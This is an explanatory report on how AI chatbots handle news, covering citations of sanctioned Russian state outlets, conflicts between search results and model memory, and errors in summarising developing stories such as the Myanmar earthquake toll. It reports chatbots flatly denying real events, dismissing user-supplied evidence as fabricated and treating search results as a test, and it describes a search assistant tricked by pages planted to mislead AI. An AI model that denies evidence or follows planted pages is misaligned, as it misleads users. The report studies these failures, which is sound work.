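Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, asked six chatbots for news from these and other sanctioned outlets. It published the results in September. According to The Insider, an independent Russian investigative outlet, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok summarised articles and supplied headlines, links and word-for-word extracts, and did not consistently mention the sanctions. Gemini and Vibe, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, resisted at first but complied after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused throughout. OpenAI said it took the findings seriously and would examine them further.

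Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) adds that the chatbots sometimes supplied this material after finding pages that described the outlets as sanctioned. In those cases, the search had already found a warning that the model could pass on to the user.

Reporters Without Borders asked for these outlets by name, so its test shows how chatbots handle sanctions, not how often Russian state media appear in ordinary answers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, came closer to measuring that frequency. It collected 300 chatbot responses about the war in Ukraine in several European languages, and nearly 18% cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state. Some of the prompts were deliberately slanted, which raises the average. ChatGPT cited such sources almost three times as often after manipulative wording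 as after neutral wording, The Insider reports. The rate was also higher for questions about conscription in Ukraine and perceptions of NATO (28.5%) than for questions about war crimes or refugees (10% or less).

Blocking a list of websites would not solve this. In three languages, ChatGPT cited an RT article that a site in Azerbaijan had reprinted, and presented it alongside verified media. Grok cited posts on X by RT staff and pro-Russian influencers. To recognise such material, an assistant has to check who wrote the text as well as where it appeared.

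Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes a separate study that also found chatbots citing an outlet under EU sanctions. OpenAI responded that the study had used a since-retired model that was available only to developers, not in the public ChatGPT. A person familiar with Anthropic told Euronews that Claude is meant to present a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. That is reasonable where people disagree about values or policy, but on a question of fact, presenting an RT article and a verified report as two perspectives makes the RT article seem more credible than it is.

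### How to search for the right report

One question from the Stanford-led test illustrates most of the procedure that the failures above suggest. On 17 February 2026, the chatbots had to say, in Arabic, how many residents the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir because of floods in late January. BBC Arabic had reported around 180,000, about 70% of the city's population. GPT-5 found two pages that gave the figure as 50,000, one of them on a Ukrainian news site. It wrote that the number was about 50,000 but then marked the option for 10,000.

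The query should contain the date, the place and the thing to be counted. "Morocco floods evacuated" will match the first reports as well as the latest ones. "Ksar el-Kebir residents evacuated total February 2026" is more likely to find later reports. The assistant should also run that query in Arabic and French. If the user leaves out the date, the assistant has to add it. For example, "Who won the legislative elections?" needs the country and the current year, or at least the word "latest". The assistant should leave half-remembered names and numbers, like "Istanbul" in the question about peace talks, out of the first query.

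The assistant should then open the most promising pages. A snippet with "50,000 evacuated" may not show whether the number covers a city, a province or the whole country, or which day the authorities gave it. The full page usually does, and it also shows whether the site is a newspaper, a shop or a comedy programme. Some publishers block AI companies from reading their pages, and the assistant then has to look for another report.

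The assistant should then check the dates, because an event, the article about it and any later update can each have a different one. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots confused the date of an event with the date of the article, and the date of a decree with the date of the vote before it. They classified only 27 errors as purely temporal, but think this number is too low because many date mistakes were classified as source divergence. A simple check is to look at the tense of the planned answer. An article from 2006 can support "A trial began in 2006", but "A trial is under way" needs a page recent enough that the trial is unlikely to have ended since.

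When several pages give different details, the assistant should trace them to the original report or count. The BBC wrote that the Canadian television series *Heated Rivalry* reportedly cost less than C$5 million (US$3.6 million) an episode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found "less than $5 million" in two outlets, one of which specified Canadian dollars, and "about $3.6 million" in the *Harvard Independent*, a student newspaper. It chose C$3.6 million because that was the most specific figure, but a specific figure is no more reliable than a vague one if its origin is unclear. The student paper's figure was very likely the same budget converted into US dollars, which Claude mislabeled as Canadian.

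For a flood in Morocco, the original source is the Moroccan authorities, and the best reports probably come from journalists in the country. For names, places and exact figures, an independent local report is usually a better starting point than a foreign summary. Local outlets are not always better, though, as prvnizpravy.cz shows, and in some countries the government controls them. Ten sites that copy one agency report count as one source.

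The last check is to compare the page with the question, detail by detail. GPT-5 should have searched again because 50,000 was not among the five options, and 180,000 would have been a natural figure to test. It made a similar mistake on a Turkish question about a governor's attendance at a memorial ceremony. It found the date 4 February 2023, which was not an option, and chose 6 February 2023. The correct answer was 4 February 2021.

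Ordinary users do not supply five options, so an assistant usually has no such warning. In a one-day comparison in April 2026, the chatbots scored 87% with options and 70–71% when they answered the same questions in their own words. An assistant can always check whether the place, period, unit and group of people on the page match those in the question. If one of them differs, it should change the query and search again.

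If a second or third search does not help, the assistant should report what it has and describe it precisely. For Ksar el-Kebir, it could write that 50,000 people were evacuated according to news reports, give the date of those reports, and add that it found no later total. For the mariners, if it finds both figures, it should give 7% according to BBC Hindi and 10–12% according to English-language maritime reports, with the year and group of workers each figure covers.

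## When retrieved reports contradict what the model remembers

Even when a search finds the right report, the model's answer may not reflect it. If the report contradicts the model's memory, the model usually answers from one or the other without telling the user about the conflict. Researchers call this disagreement a context-memory conflict, where "context" means the text the model reads before it answers. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) distinguishes it from disagreement between two retrieved documents and from inconsistency within memory, where a model answers the same question differently when the wording changes.

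A model can stick to what it learned in training despite a report that corrects it, or it can abandon sound information because an unreliable page contradicts it. Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. For example, a model that always followed its search results would rarely be out of date, but it would repeat every hoax the search turned up.

### Keeping the old belief

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. At the end of that month, journalists in the EBU and BBC audit asked AI assistants "Who is the Pope?", and three answered that it was Francis.

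Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025. On 28 May, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle, in Swedish, that he was the current leader of the Catholic Church. One of its two links led to an unrelated Wikipedia article about Yle. A day later, Gemini answered the Dutch broadcaster NOS without links and suggested searching NOS's websites for articles about "Pope Francis", a search that would soon have shown that he was dead. On 30 May, Copilot told NOS both that Francis was the current pope and that he had died on 21 April 2025. It linked both statements to the Dutch Wikipedia article about him.

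These answers probably have different causes. Gemini's shows no sign of a search. ChatGPT seems to have searched, found pages about the broadcaster, and named the pope from memory. Only Copilot's answer contains the fact that should have corrected it, the date of Francis's death. The model still had to infer from that date that someone else is now pope, despite years of training text that called Francis the pope. Searching for the office ("current pope") is safer than searching for the person, because the results are more likely to name the successor.

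Other answers in the audit had similar errors. In May 2025, ChatGPT told the German broadcaster DW that Olaf Scholz was chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg was NATO's secretary general. Scholz had left office that month, but Stoltenberg had left the previous October. Also in May, Gemini told Radio France that Donald Trump might be re-elected. Gemini clearly had the right source in that case, because it cited a White House page with the correct information.

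Models overrode the evidence they had found in 8.2% of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified. The share was 21.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and between 5.8% and 9.7% for each of the other models.

Gemini 3 Pro's figure is high partly because it made few other errors. It got about 132 of 2,100 questions wrong, so 21.2% of its errors is only 28 answers. GPT-4o mini got about 651 wrong, so it must have overridden the evidence at least 37 times. Gemini 3 Pro still made more of these errors than other accurate systems, since Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash could each have made at most about ten.

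Across all six systems, about 1% of answers were wrong because the model overrode the retrieved evidence. This count omits cases in which a model rightly rejected a bad page, so it cannot show whether overriding the evidence does more harm than good. Some of the errors are also debatable. For example, the BBC gave the length of the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles (about 4,023 km), and the test marked the standard figure of 4,096 km as wrong.

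### Denying that something happened

A model with no record of an event may answer that it never happened. The astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the International Space Station for a planned eight-day stay but remained there for just over nine months because their spacecraft had malfunctioned. When Yle asked Gemini in Finnish why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it replied that they had not been, and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. The Portuguese broadcaster RTP got a similar answer on 10 June 2025. Gemini called the idea a misconception and said no astronauts were currently stranded. That was true, because the two had returned in March, but RTP had asked about the past.

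A more prominent case followed on 3 January 2026, when US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen", according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Perplexity replied that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that the system spent less computing power on the question.

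*Wired* called these answers expected behaviour, since the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed. When it asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. Its training data had almost certainly not changed in two days, so the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. A single repeat is weak evidence, and by then there was also more coverage to find. Still, the old training data explains why the model did not know about the raid but doesn't explain why it flatly denied it.

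The models in those two replies contradicted the user from memory, and a model may do so even when the user supplies documents. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, having forgotten to switch on its search tool. Storyboard18, an Indian news site, reports that he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google results. The model called them fabricated and listed supposed signs of AI manipulation. Once search was on, it checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologised. Some caution is reasonable, because a user can paste in anything, but Gemini should have said only that it could not check the articles.

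A model sometimes doubts search results even when it ran the search itself. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, examines the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro writes before it answers. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning described the search results, which were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, as resembling satire or an alternate reality. For another question, it called the results "almost certainly simulated" and treated the date in its prompt, which developers supply to prevent this kind of confusion, as further evidence of a test.

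Kaufman found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. His examples are too few to show how often such doubts arise, but the doubts could plausibly explain Gemini 3 Pro's high share of overrides in the Stanford-led test, which took place in the same month.

Models can leave such questions open. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) let seven models answer "unknown" when judging whether claims were true. They chose it for 15–36% of claims about reported events and 3–5% of claims about established knowledge.

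### Experiments on memory and documents

In controlled experiments, models have usually given up correct answers from memory more often than they have held on to wrong ones. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models of that period on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered once from memory and once with a document that contained the correct answer. The researchers then altered the answer in the document, for example by multiplying a number by between 0.1 and 10, and asked again.

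One study defines "context bias" as following a wrong document when the remembered answer was right, and "prior bias" as keeping a wrong remembered answer when the document was right. When only the remembered answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's error 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, no model kept its own answer more than 8% of the time.

The models were less likely to adopt a wrong value from a document when the value was absurd. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for a certain use, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, but the correct figure was 30 mg. It kept its answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, and switched to the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg. The models also followed the document less often when they had given their own answer a high probability.

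Wu and colleagues used that probability to build a correction. It compares the probability the model assigns to its answer with and without the document, adjusts for the different spread of the two sets of scores, and keeps the answer with the higher adjusted score. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75% and its context bias fell by about two thirds, but its prior bias rose from 2% to 8.5%.

For news, that side effect could be serious. The probability reflects how consistently the training text supported an answer, not whether the answer is still true. Twelve years of text named Francis as pope, so a model would probably give his name a very high probability, and the correction could favour it over a report that Leo is now pope. Judging a document by its plausibility has a similar weakness. A tenfold dose is suspicious because safe doses do not change overnight, but real news is often surprising.

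Questions are dangerous when the model already has an old answer, but for entirely new events it often has no remembered answer that could conflict with the document. ClashEval included 238 questions based on Associated Press articles from March 2024. The models answered 6–11% of them correctly from memory and 91–97% when given the right article.

More recent models also follow documents readily, but how readily depends on how the conflict arises. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and showed them a sentence with a false answer to each. In one version, the model saw the sentence before answering. In another, it had already given its own answer. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the instructions warned that the document might contain errors and told the model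 to use its own knowledge.

| Model | Adopted the false answer when it saw the sentence first | When it had already answered | When told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

Once models had answered, they were less likely to change their answers about well-known facts than about obscure ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on 95% of the questions about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, but on only 72% of those about the most-viewed. That is a bad sign for news, because popes and chancellors are among the best-known subjects. An assistant may therefore be less likely to accept a new report when a user offers it to correct an outdated answer than when the user supplies it at the start.

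The instructions had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to rely only on the document, all five adopted the false answer every time. He suggests that a system prompt could partly protect against planted text by telling a model to check unverified sources against its own knowledge. An assistant that handles news would also need to be told to consider whether the fact could have changed since its training cutoff. Otherwise, this check could make it reject a correct report.

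Differences in setup also explain why earlier results seemed to conflict. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the names in existing passages, and models ignored the document about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models newly written, fluent passages, and the models followed 96% of them. Jeripity Venkata points out that swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage describing the original person, so the text no longer quite makes sense.

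His own results also need care because every document was false, so following it was always a mistake, whereas a news report found by a search is usually right. Most of the facts were also ones that do not change. He cites an earlier study by Marjanović and colleagues that included changeable facts. In that study, a fact's tendency to change predicted a model's resistance to a document better than the fact's popularity did. He found no such effect in his own data and calls for a test on changing facts.

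Researchers have also looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some heads seem to promote answers from memory and others answers from the document. But *Memory vs. Context* cites work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which heads switched roles when the conflict changed slightly, so adjusting a single head is unlikely to be a reliable fix.

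### Giving recent headlines too much weight

Forecasting tests show how news can make a model's sound judgement worse, because researchers can compare its answers with and without the news. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets. The models first answered without outside information, then with up to ten news snippets from before each question was created.

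Average accuracy across the four models hardly changed, from 64% without news to 62% with it. It rose from 47% to 59% on finance and from 52% to 59% on sport, but fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment and from 68% to 58% on technology. Each category had only 25 questions, so these figures are rough.

A model was asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, it correctly answered no, with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that tariffs were "likely" to reach 150%, it answered yes. Headlines about record highs also led a model to predict wrongly that the S&P 500 share index would pass 6,050 on a certain day. News snippets can also change how a model interprets a question. One model correctly took "MATS" to be an academic programme, but after reading the news it decided that MATS was the Mid-America Trucking Show.

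Forecasters predict events that no report can yet confirm, so these results do not mean that an assistant should distrust news about what has already happened. But an assistant can still make the same mistake as in the tariff error, for example by reading "minister expected to resign" and writing that the minister has resigned.

A false report can do more damage than a misread one. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which uses AI to answer search queries, told users that Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a fake news article alongside an unrelated ABC News report. Press reports linked the case to web pages designed to mislead AI systems. DuckDuckGo corrected the result and said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked".

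The leading chatbots seem to handle false stories better than that. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One story blamed Ukraine for damage that Russian shelling had done to a historic Ukrainian monastery. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but AI summaries above search results did worse.

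Newer models may be one reason this result is much better than ClashEval's. Another may be that ClashEval's main test supplied a single document, which a model could check only against its memory. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents, GPT-4o's rate of adopting the false answer fell from 58% to 38%. A chatbot that searches the web can also find reports that contradict a false one.

### Weighing a report against memory

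Bayes' rule shows how far a report should change a belief. Suppose an office changes hands with a probability of 10% a year, and the model's training cutoff was 18 months ago. The chance that someone new holds the office is

*p = 1 − 0.9^1.5 ≈ 0.146,*

or about 15%. Before searching, the remembered name is therefore still the best guess.

The assistant then finds a dated report from a reliable news organisation that names a successor. The rule is easiest to apply with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

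*odds after = odds before × (chance of finding this report if the office has changed hands ÷ chance of finding it if not).*

Before the search, the odds that the office has changed hands are 0.146 ÷ 0.854, or 0.17. If it has, a search will probably find such a report, say 90% of the time. If it has not, the report would require a serious mistake by a reliable outlet, which might happen in 0.2% of cases. The first percentage is 450 times the second, so the odds rise to about 77 to 1, a probability of 99%. The table repeats the calculation for weaker evidence, again with illustrative figures.

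| What the search finds | Chance of finding it if the office has changed hands | Chance if it has not | Ratio | Probability of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable, dated report naming a successor | 90% | 0.2% | 450 | 99% |
| An undated page on an unknown site naming a successor | 60% | 5% | 12 | 67% |
| Two such pages, independent of each other | 36% | 0.25% | 144 | 96% |
| A headline saying a successor is "expected" | 60% | 20% | 3 | 34% |
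| No report of a change | 10% | 99.8% | 0.1 | 2% |

At 67%, the new name is the better guess, but it will be wrong one time in three. A second independent page giving the same name makes it nearly certain. The last row assumes a prominent office, where a change would almost certainly make the news. For a village mayor, finding no report is much weaker evidence that the office hasn't changed hands.

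The result also depends on the model's estimate of how much time has passed. A model that assumes no time has passed since its training cutoff might put the chance of a change at 0.1%. The same reliable report would then raise it to just 31%, and the model would conclude that the report was probably wrong. This could explain why Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning treated real search results as satire.

Some events are too unusual for a model to estimate how often they happen. The capture of Maduro and the deaths of Trump and Vance from rabies would both look absurd to a model trained in 2024, so it has to use the amount of coverage, not its memory, to tell which story is true. News organisations around the world reported the raid in Caracas within hours. They would also have reported the deaths of a president and vice president, so a lone article on an obscure site is a strong sign that the story is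 false.

### Which one to believe

If a fact can change, the assistant should trust a reliable report dated after its training cutoff over its memory, however confident it is. The report must state that the change has happened, not that someone expects it. The assistant does not need to mention its outdated memory, but naming the predecessor can help a user who also remembers the old name, as in "Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025."

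The assistant should look for a second, independent source if the page is undated, comes from an unknown site or makes a claim that many outlets would normally cover. It should do the same if the page contradicts the model's memory of a fact that does not change, such as a famous politician's birthplace. Events after the training cutoff cannot explain that discrepancy, so either the page or the memory is wrong. The memory deserves considerable weight in such cases, because many texts will have repeated the fact.

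If another search does not settle the question, the assistant should tell the user that its sources conflict and give their dates. For example, it could say, "My training data, which ends in January 2025, lists X as minister. One undated page lists Y, but I found no other report of a change." The assistant should never call an event false just because it has no record of it.

When an assistant accepts a new fact, it should also correct everything in its answer that depends on that fact. Once Copilot had the date of Francis's death, it should have dropped the word "current" and looked up his successor. Checking the finished answer against the dates in it would have caught the error, since Francis died in April and could not still have been pope at the end of May.

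## Summarising a story that is still changing

An assistant can find reliable reports, trust them over its memory and still write a false summary. Reports that were all accurate when published may come from different days, count different things or repeat a single original report. This happens most often while journalists are still adding and correcting facts.

### Which questions went wrong most often

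In the EBU and BBC audit, journalists put the same 30 core questions to each assistant, so the EBU could compare questions as well as assistants. The table shows the share of answers to a question that had a significant issue, the most serious rating, not counting faults in sourcing. It lists the six questions with the highest shares and four of those with the lowest.

| Question | Answers with a significant issue |
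|---|---|
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| Why did the US bomb Yemen? | 46% |
| How did Trump calculate the tariffs? | 46% |
| Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | 40% |
| Is climate change getting better? | 38% |
| Is Türkiye in the EU? | 18% |
| Why were NASA astronauts stuck in space? | 16% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |

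Each question had about 90 answers, so one percentage point is roughly one answer and the order at the top means little. But the gap between 47% and 9% is far too wide to be chance. Both of those questions ask for a single number, but the number of World Cup hosts had been the same in every report for years, while the Myanmar toll changed daily. Questions about slower-moving subjects can cause trouble too. Little about Orbán's rule changes from day to day, and the EBU attributes the problems with that question to the mixing of fact and opinion.

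The earthquake struck on 28 March 2025, and the journalists collected the assistants' answers about two months later. The EBU had to settle the questions well in advance, and it warns that few of the stories were still developing when the assistants answered. The audit's results may therefore make assistants look better than they would on developing news. On the other hand, the web is full of outdated death tolls two months after a disaster, while an assistant has only one or two to choose from on the first morning.

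The Stanford-led test could not measure this problem well because each of its questions came from a single article. An assistant could score highly on it and still be poor at combining five articles.

### Wrong order and invented causes

Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants "often combine information from articles published at different times". The resulting summary can describe a sequence of events that never happened.

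The BBC asked ChatGPT about Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction was quashed after he had spent more than 38 years in prison. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation "following his exoneration". According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began during the appeal. ChatGPT's version suggests that the police waited for the court's ruling before looking for the real killer. The BBC journalist who graded the answer called it materially unfair to the police and said it would lead to an editorial complaint.

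When the German broadcaster ZDF asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Copilot went further and implied that the public reaction had led to his resignation as Donald Trump's special adviser. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), a companion to the audit, notes that nothing on the public record supports this. The ZDF page that Copilot cited was a photo gallery that did not specifically address the question.

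Sometimes one episode in a story did cause an event, but the assistant attributes the event to another. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Trump's "tariff escalation caused a stock market crash in April 2025". Radio-Canada's evaluator objected that the dispute with Canada and Mexico had not caused the turmoil, which came from the announcement of "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April. An answer that combines several rounds of tariffs can easily attribute the crash to the wrong one.

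An outdated report can also omit important events. In June 2025, Copilot told the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne that the stranded NASA astronauts were expected back in February. Anyone who knows the date can spot that mistake, but an omission is much harder to notice. When the Italian broadcaster Rai asked about the recovery of the sunken yacht *Bayesian*, Copilot didn't mention that a diver had died during the preparations almost a month earlier, which had delayed the work considerably.

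An assistant could prevent many of these errors by sorting events by the date they happened, not the date of the article, before it writes. It should write "after" only if it knows both dates, and "because" only if a source states the cause. "Following" is risky because readers can take it to mean either "after" or "because of".

### The Myanmar death toll, day by day

The reported toll of the Myanmar earthquake shows how quickly accurate figures become inconsistent with one another. Saksornchai (2025) reported two totals for 29 March for the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, and Rising (2025) gave AP's figure for 31 March. MIA's *Death toll rises to 2,700 after Myanmar earthquake* (2025) gives numbers for 1 April from the German agency dpa, and Eleven Myanmar's *Earthquake death toll rises to 2,886 as rescue efforts continue* (2025) gives the numbers for 2 April. Rising's *More bodies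 found as Myanmar earthquake death toll rises to 3,145* (2025) gives AP's toll for 3 April, and Oneindia's *Myanmar Earthquake Death Toll Rises To 3,145 As More Bodies Found* adds the numbers of injured and missing.

| Date in 2025 | Dead | Injured | Missing | Dead plus missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | 1,002 | | | |
| 29 March, hours later | 1,644 | | | |
| 31 March | more than 1,700 | | | |
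| 1 April, morning | 2,719 | more than 4,500 | about 440 | about 3,160 |
| 2 April, 8 a.m. | 2,886 | 4,639 | 373 | 3,259 |
| 3 April | 3,145 | 4,589 | 221 | 3,366 |

The toll rose by 64% within hours on 29 March, but the count of injured people fell by 50 between 2 and 3 April, possibly because some of them had died or officials had removed duplicates. An assistant therefore cannot simply take the highest number it finds.

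The reports also cover different areas. Saksornchai gave 1,644 as Myanmar's toll. *Myanmar, Thailand earthquake death toll jumps to over 1,600* (Rising and Saksornchai, 2025), another version of AP's coverage that day, used a rounded figure for an earthquake that had struck both countries.

An assistant that took a number from each of several pages could write this:

> The earthquake in Myanmar and Thailand killed more than 1,600 people, 1,002 of them in Myanmar. Officials have since confirmed 3,145 deaths, with 4,639 people injured and 440 missing.

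Every number in this answer comes from a news report, but the answer is badly misleading. The first sentence implies that about 600 people died in Thailand. The figure of 1,644 for Myanmar alone suggests that nearly all the deaths were there. In the second sentence, the number of missing people is two days older than the number of deaths, so some people are probably counted in both. Adding the two gives 3,585, which is 219 more than the total for 3 April. The three bulletins from 1 to 3 April each give figures for the dead, injured and missing. Those figures can be combined in 27 ways, and only three of the combinations use figures from the same day.

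A good answer on 3 April would have been shorter:

> Myanmar's military government has reported 3,145 deaths as of 3 April, up from 2,886 the day before. The number will probably rise, because 221 people are still missing. Local media report much higher casualty figures.

This names the government because "officials" could also mean Myanmar's shadow government, which was coordinating the fight against the military and making its own announcements about the earthquake. The date lets the user see how old the figure is, even if they read the answer a week later.

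A claim about which way the toll will move also needs evidence. On 1 April, the military leader, Min Aung Hlaing, said that the toll would probably pass 3,000 and that the missing were likely to be dead. The dead and missing that morning totalled about 3,160, and the official toll almost reached that number two days later. By then the combined total had grown by about 200, so officials were still learning of victims they had not counted as dead or missing. The 1 April total was too low as a forecast of the final toll.

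Reported death tolls can fall as well as rise. The BBC warned in guidance for its news website that initial reports can be too high. Unless an assistant has evidence of which way the figure will move, such as a list of missing people or an official forecast, it should say only that the figure may change.

Someone who asked in late May needed a more recent figure than any in the table. The assistant could still have used the same form for its answer. If the latest reports showed that the count had been stable for some weeks, it might have said so.

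### Losing the words that limit a claim

A summary can use the right report and the right number and still be wrong because it omits a qualifier. For example, it might drop "proposed" and describe a bill as a law, or change "at least 1,000 dead" to exactly 1,000. Such errors were rare in the Stanford-led test, but an answer to a multiple-choice question about a number will often count as correct even if the assistant has dropped the "at least".

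That phrase is especially useful in a developing story because it marks the number as a minimum. Without it, a user who sees a higher figure the next day may conclude that one of the reports was wrong.

A similar problem arose when assistants were asked about the Myanmar earthquake. Soon after it struck, the US Geological Survey published an estimate of the likely deaths. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE explained that the correct description was a 35% probability of a toll between 10,000 and 100,000. Perplexity gave Rai that range and added that the figures "have not been officially confirmed", which makes a forecast sound like a count awaiting confirmation. Gemini told RTVE that the toll "could exceed 10,000" according to the initial estimate. This at least presents it as a possibility, but omits how likely the agency thought it was.

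Omitting a denominator can do even more harm. ChatGPT's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, only 29 of the 219 had enough data for a detailed study, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. A reader of ChatGPT's answer could conclude that the share was 11%, when it was 86% of the events that researchers could study.

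Small changes to a verb or a place have the same effect. Perplexity told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years, but one of its sources had said he had *ruled* for 25 years, four of them as prime minister. ChatGPT told the BBC that there had been seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe", but that was the number for the UK alone.

When an assistant repeats a fact from a page, it should keep any qualifier until a newer report justifies changing it. For example, it should change "proposed" to "enacted" only when it has a report that the law has passed. In a long conversation, it should reread the original page instead of summarising its own summary, because each rewrite could drop a qualifier.

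### How many sources is that really?

If four outlets report the same death toll, an assistant may treat the number as confirmed four times even when all four articles are copies of one report, as happened after the Myanmar earthquake. The report on PBS's site on 3 April was an AP dispatch, and Oneindia's report, The Himalayan Times' *Myanmar earthquake death toll rises to 3,145 as more bodies found* and TribLive's article of the same name (2025) all opened with almost exactly the same paragraph.

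In the previous section's calculation, a second page naming a new office-holder raised the probability only because it was independent of the first. Copies of the first page would not have raised it, no matter how many the search found.

Bylines are the easiest way to spot copies. The byline of *Myanmar declares week of mourning as quake death toll rises* (Burke, 2025), published by the German broadcaster DW, includes "with dpa, AFP, Reuters", so the article may share material with a Reuters report. Identical sentences and matching sets of exact figures, such as 3,145 dead, 4,589 injured and 221 missing, are also signs of copying.

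Even reports by different journalists may rely on the same source for the fact that matters. AP, dpa and Eleven Myanmar all took their figures from Myanmar's military authorities. Together they are strong evidence of what the authorities announced, but they don't show that anyone else counted the dead. An independent check would need another source, such as hospital records or an aid organisation's own count. The reports in local media suggested that such a check might give a much higher total.

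AFP (2018), the French news agency, tells its journalists to ask where an aid worker learned a casualty toll. An assistant can likewise check where each page it finds got its toll. If every page's number traces back to one ministry, the assistant has only one source and should name the ministry.

A long list of links can hide this from the user. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked about the Myanmar toll, Perplexity listed 19 web addresses under its answer but referred to only three in the text.

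### Newsroom rules for breaking news

News organisations have long had rules for stories like this, partly because they have made the same mistakes. In January 2011, the US public broadcaster NPR wrongly reported that Congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords had died after a shooting. A friend of hers, who was outside the operating room with her mother, begged a reporter to have the story stopped. According to MPR News' *More gaffes revealed in incorrect Giffords report* (2011), NPR replied that it was sticking to the story because it had two sources. Scott Simon, an NPR presenter, later objected that two sources are not reliable if neither is in a position to know.

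The false report also spread to other outlets. Broadcasting & Cable's *NPR Explains Erroneous Report of Giffords' Death* recounts that ABC's website, relying on other organisations' reports, announced the death in a banner for about ten minutes. An assistant searching then would have found what looked like confirmation from another major network.

The usual rule is still two sources. PBS generally requires its producers to have at least two authoritative, independent sources on the record before they include breaking news. Older BBC guidance, submitted to the Leveson Inquiry into the British press, was more flexible. According to the BBC's *Breaking News*, the website generally aimed for two independent sources, but one, such as a BBC correspondent, could be enough. Editors could run a story from the Press Association, the British news agency, but had to treat details such as a specific death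 toll with caution until they had confirmed them. BBC News' *News Online Guidance* allowed a report from a single international agency only with great care and clear attribution.

Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells journalists to cross-check information, to be explicit about what they don't know, and never to write "sources" when they have only one. It also says "it's better to be late than wrong". In a memo about a story that rested mainly on President Trump's account, NPR (2019) told its staff to keep attributing the details to him and to say that NPR had not verified them independently.

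An assistant can follow the attribution rules unchanged by naming the source of each claim, giving the date and not citing "sources" when it has only one. It answers within seconds, so it cannot delay a report as a newspaper can, but it can give what is settled and say that the rest is not yet known. The two-source rule also works if the assistant applies Simon's condition. A statement from the hospital treating Giffords would have been better evidence than any number of politicians repeating a rumour.

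Other rules depend on things an assistant cannot do. The BBC's editors could phone someone to check a death toll. Reuters may publish a story from a single anonymous source in exceptional cases, under a special authorisation procedure, and its editors can find out who the source is. An assistant that reads the published story cannot assess the source, so it should keep the attribution, as in "Reuters reports, citing one unnamed official", and not present the claim as established.

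NPR has also used a standing notice that warns that some early reports will turn out to be wrong and promises updates, according to Poynter, a journalism institute. A general warning like this is less useful from an assistant, because users would see it so often that they would stop reading it. It is better to say which detail is likely to change. Most assistants also cannot keep a promise of updates, since an answer normally doesn't change until the user asks again.

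### Correcting an earlier answer

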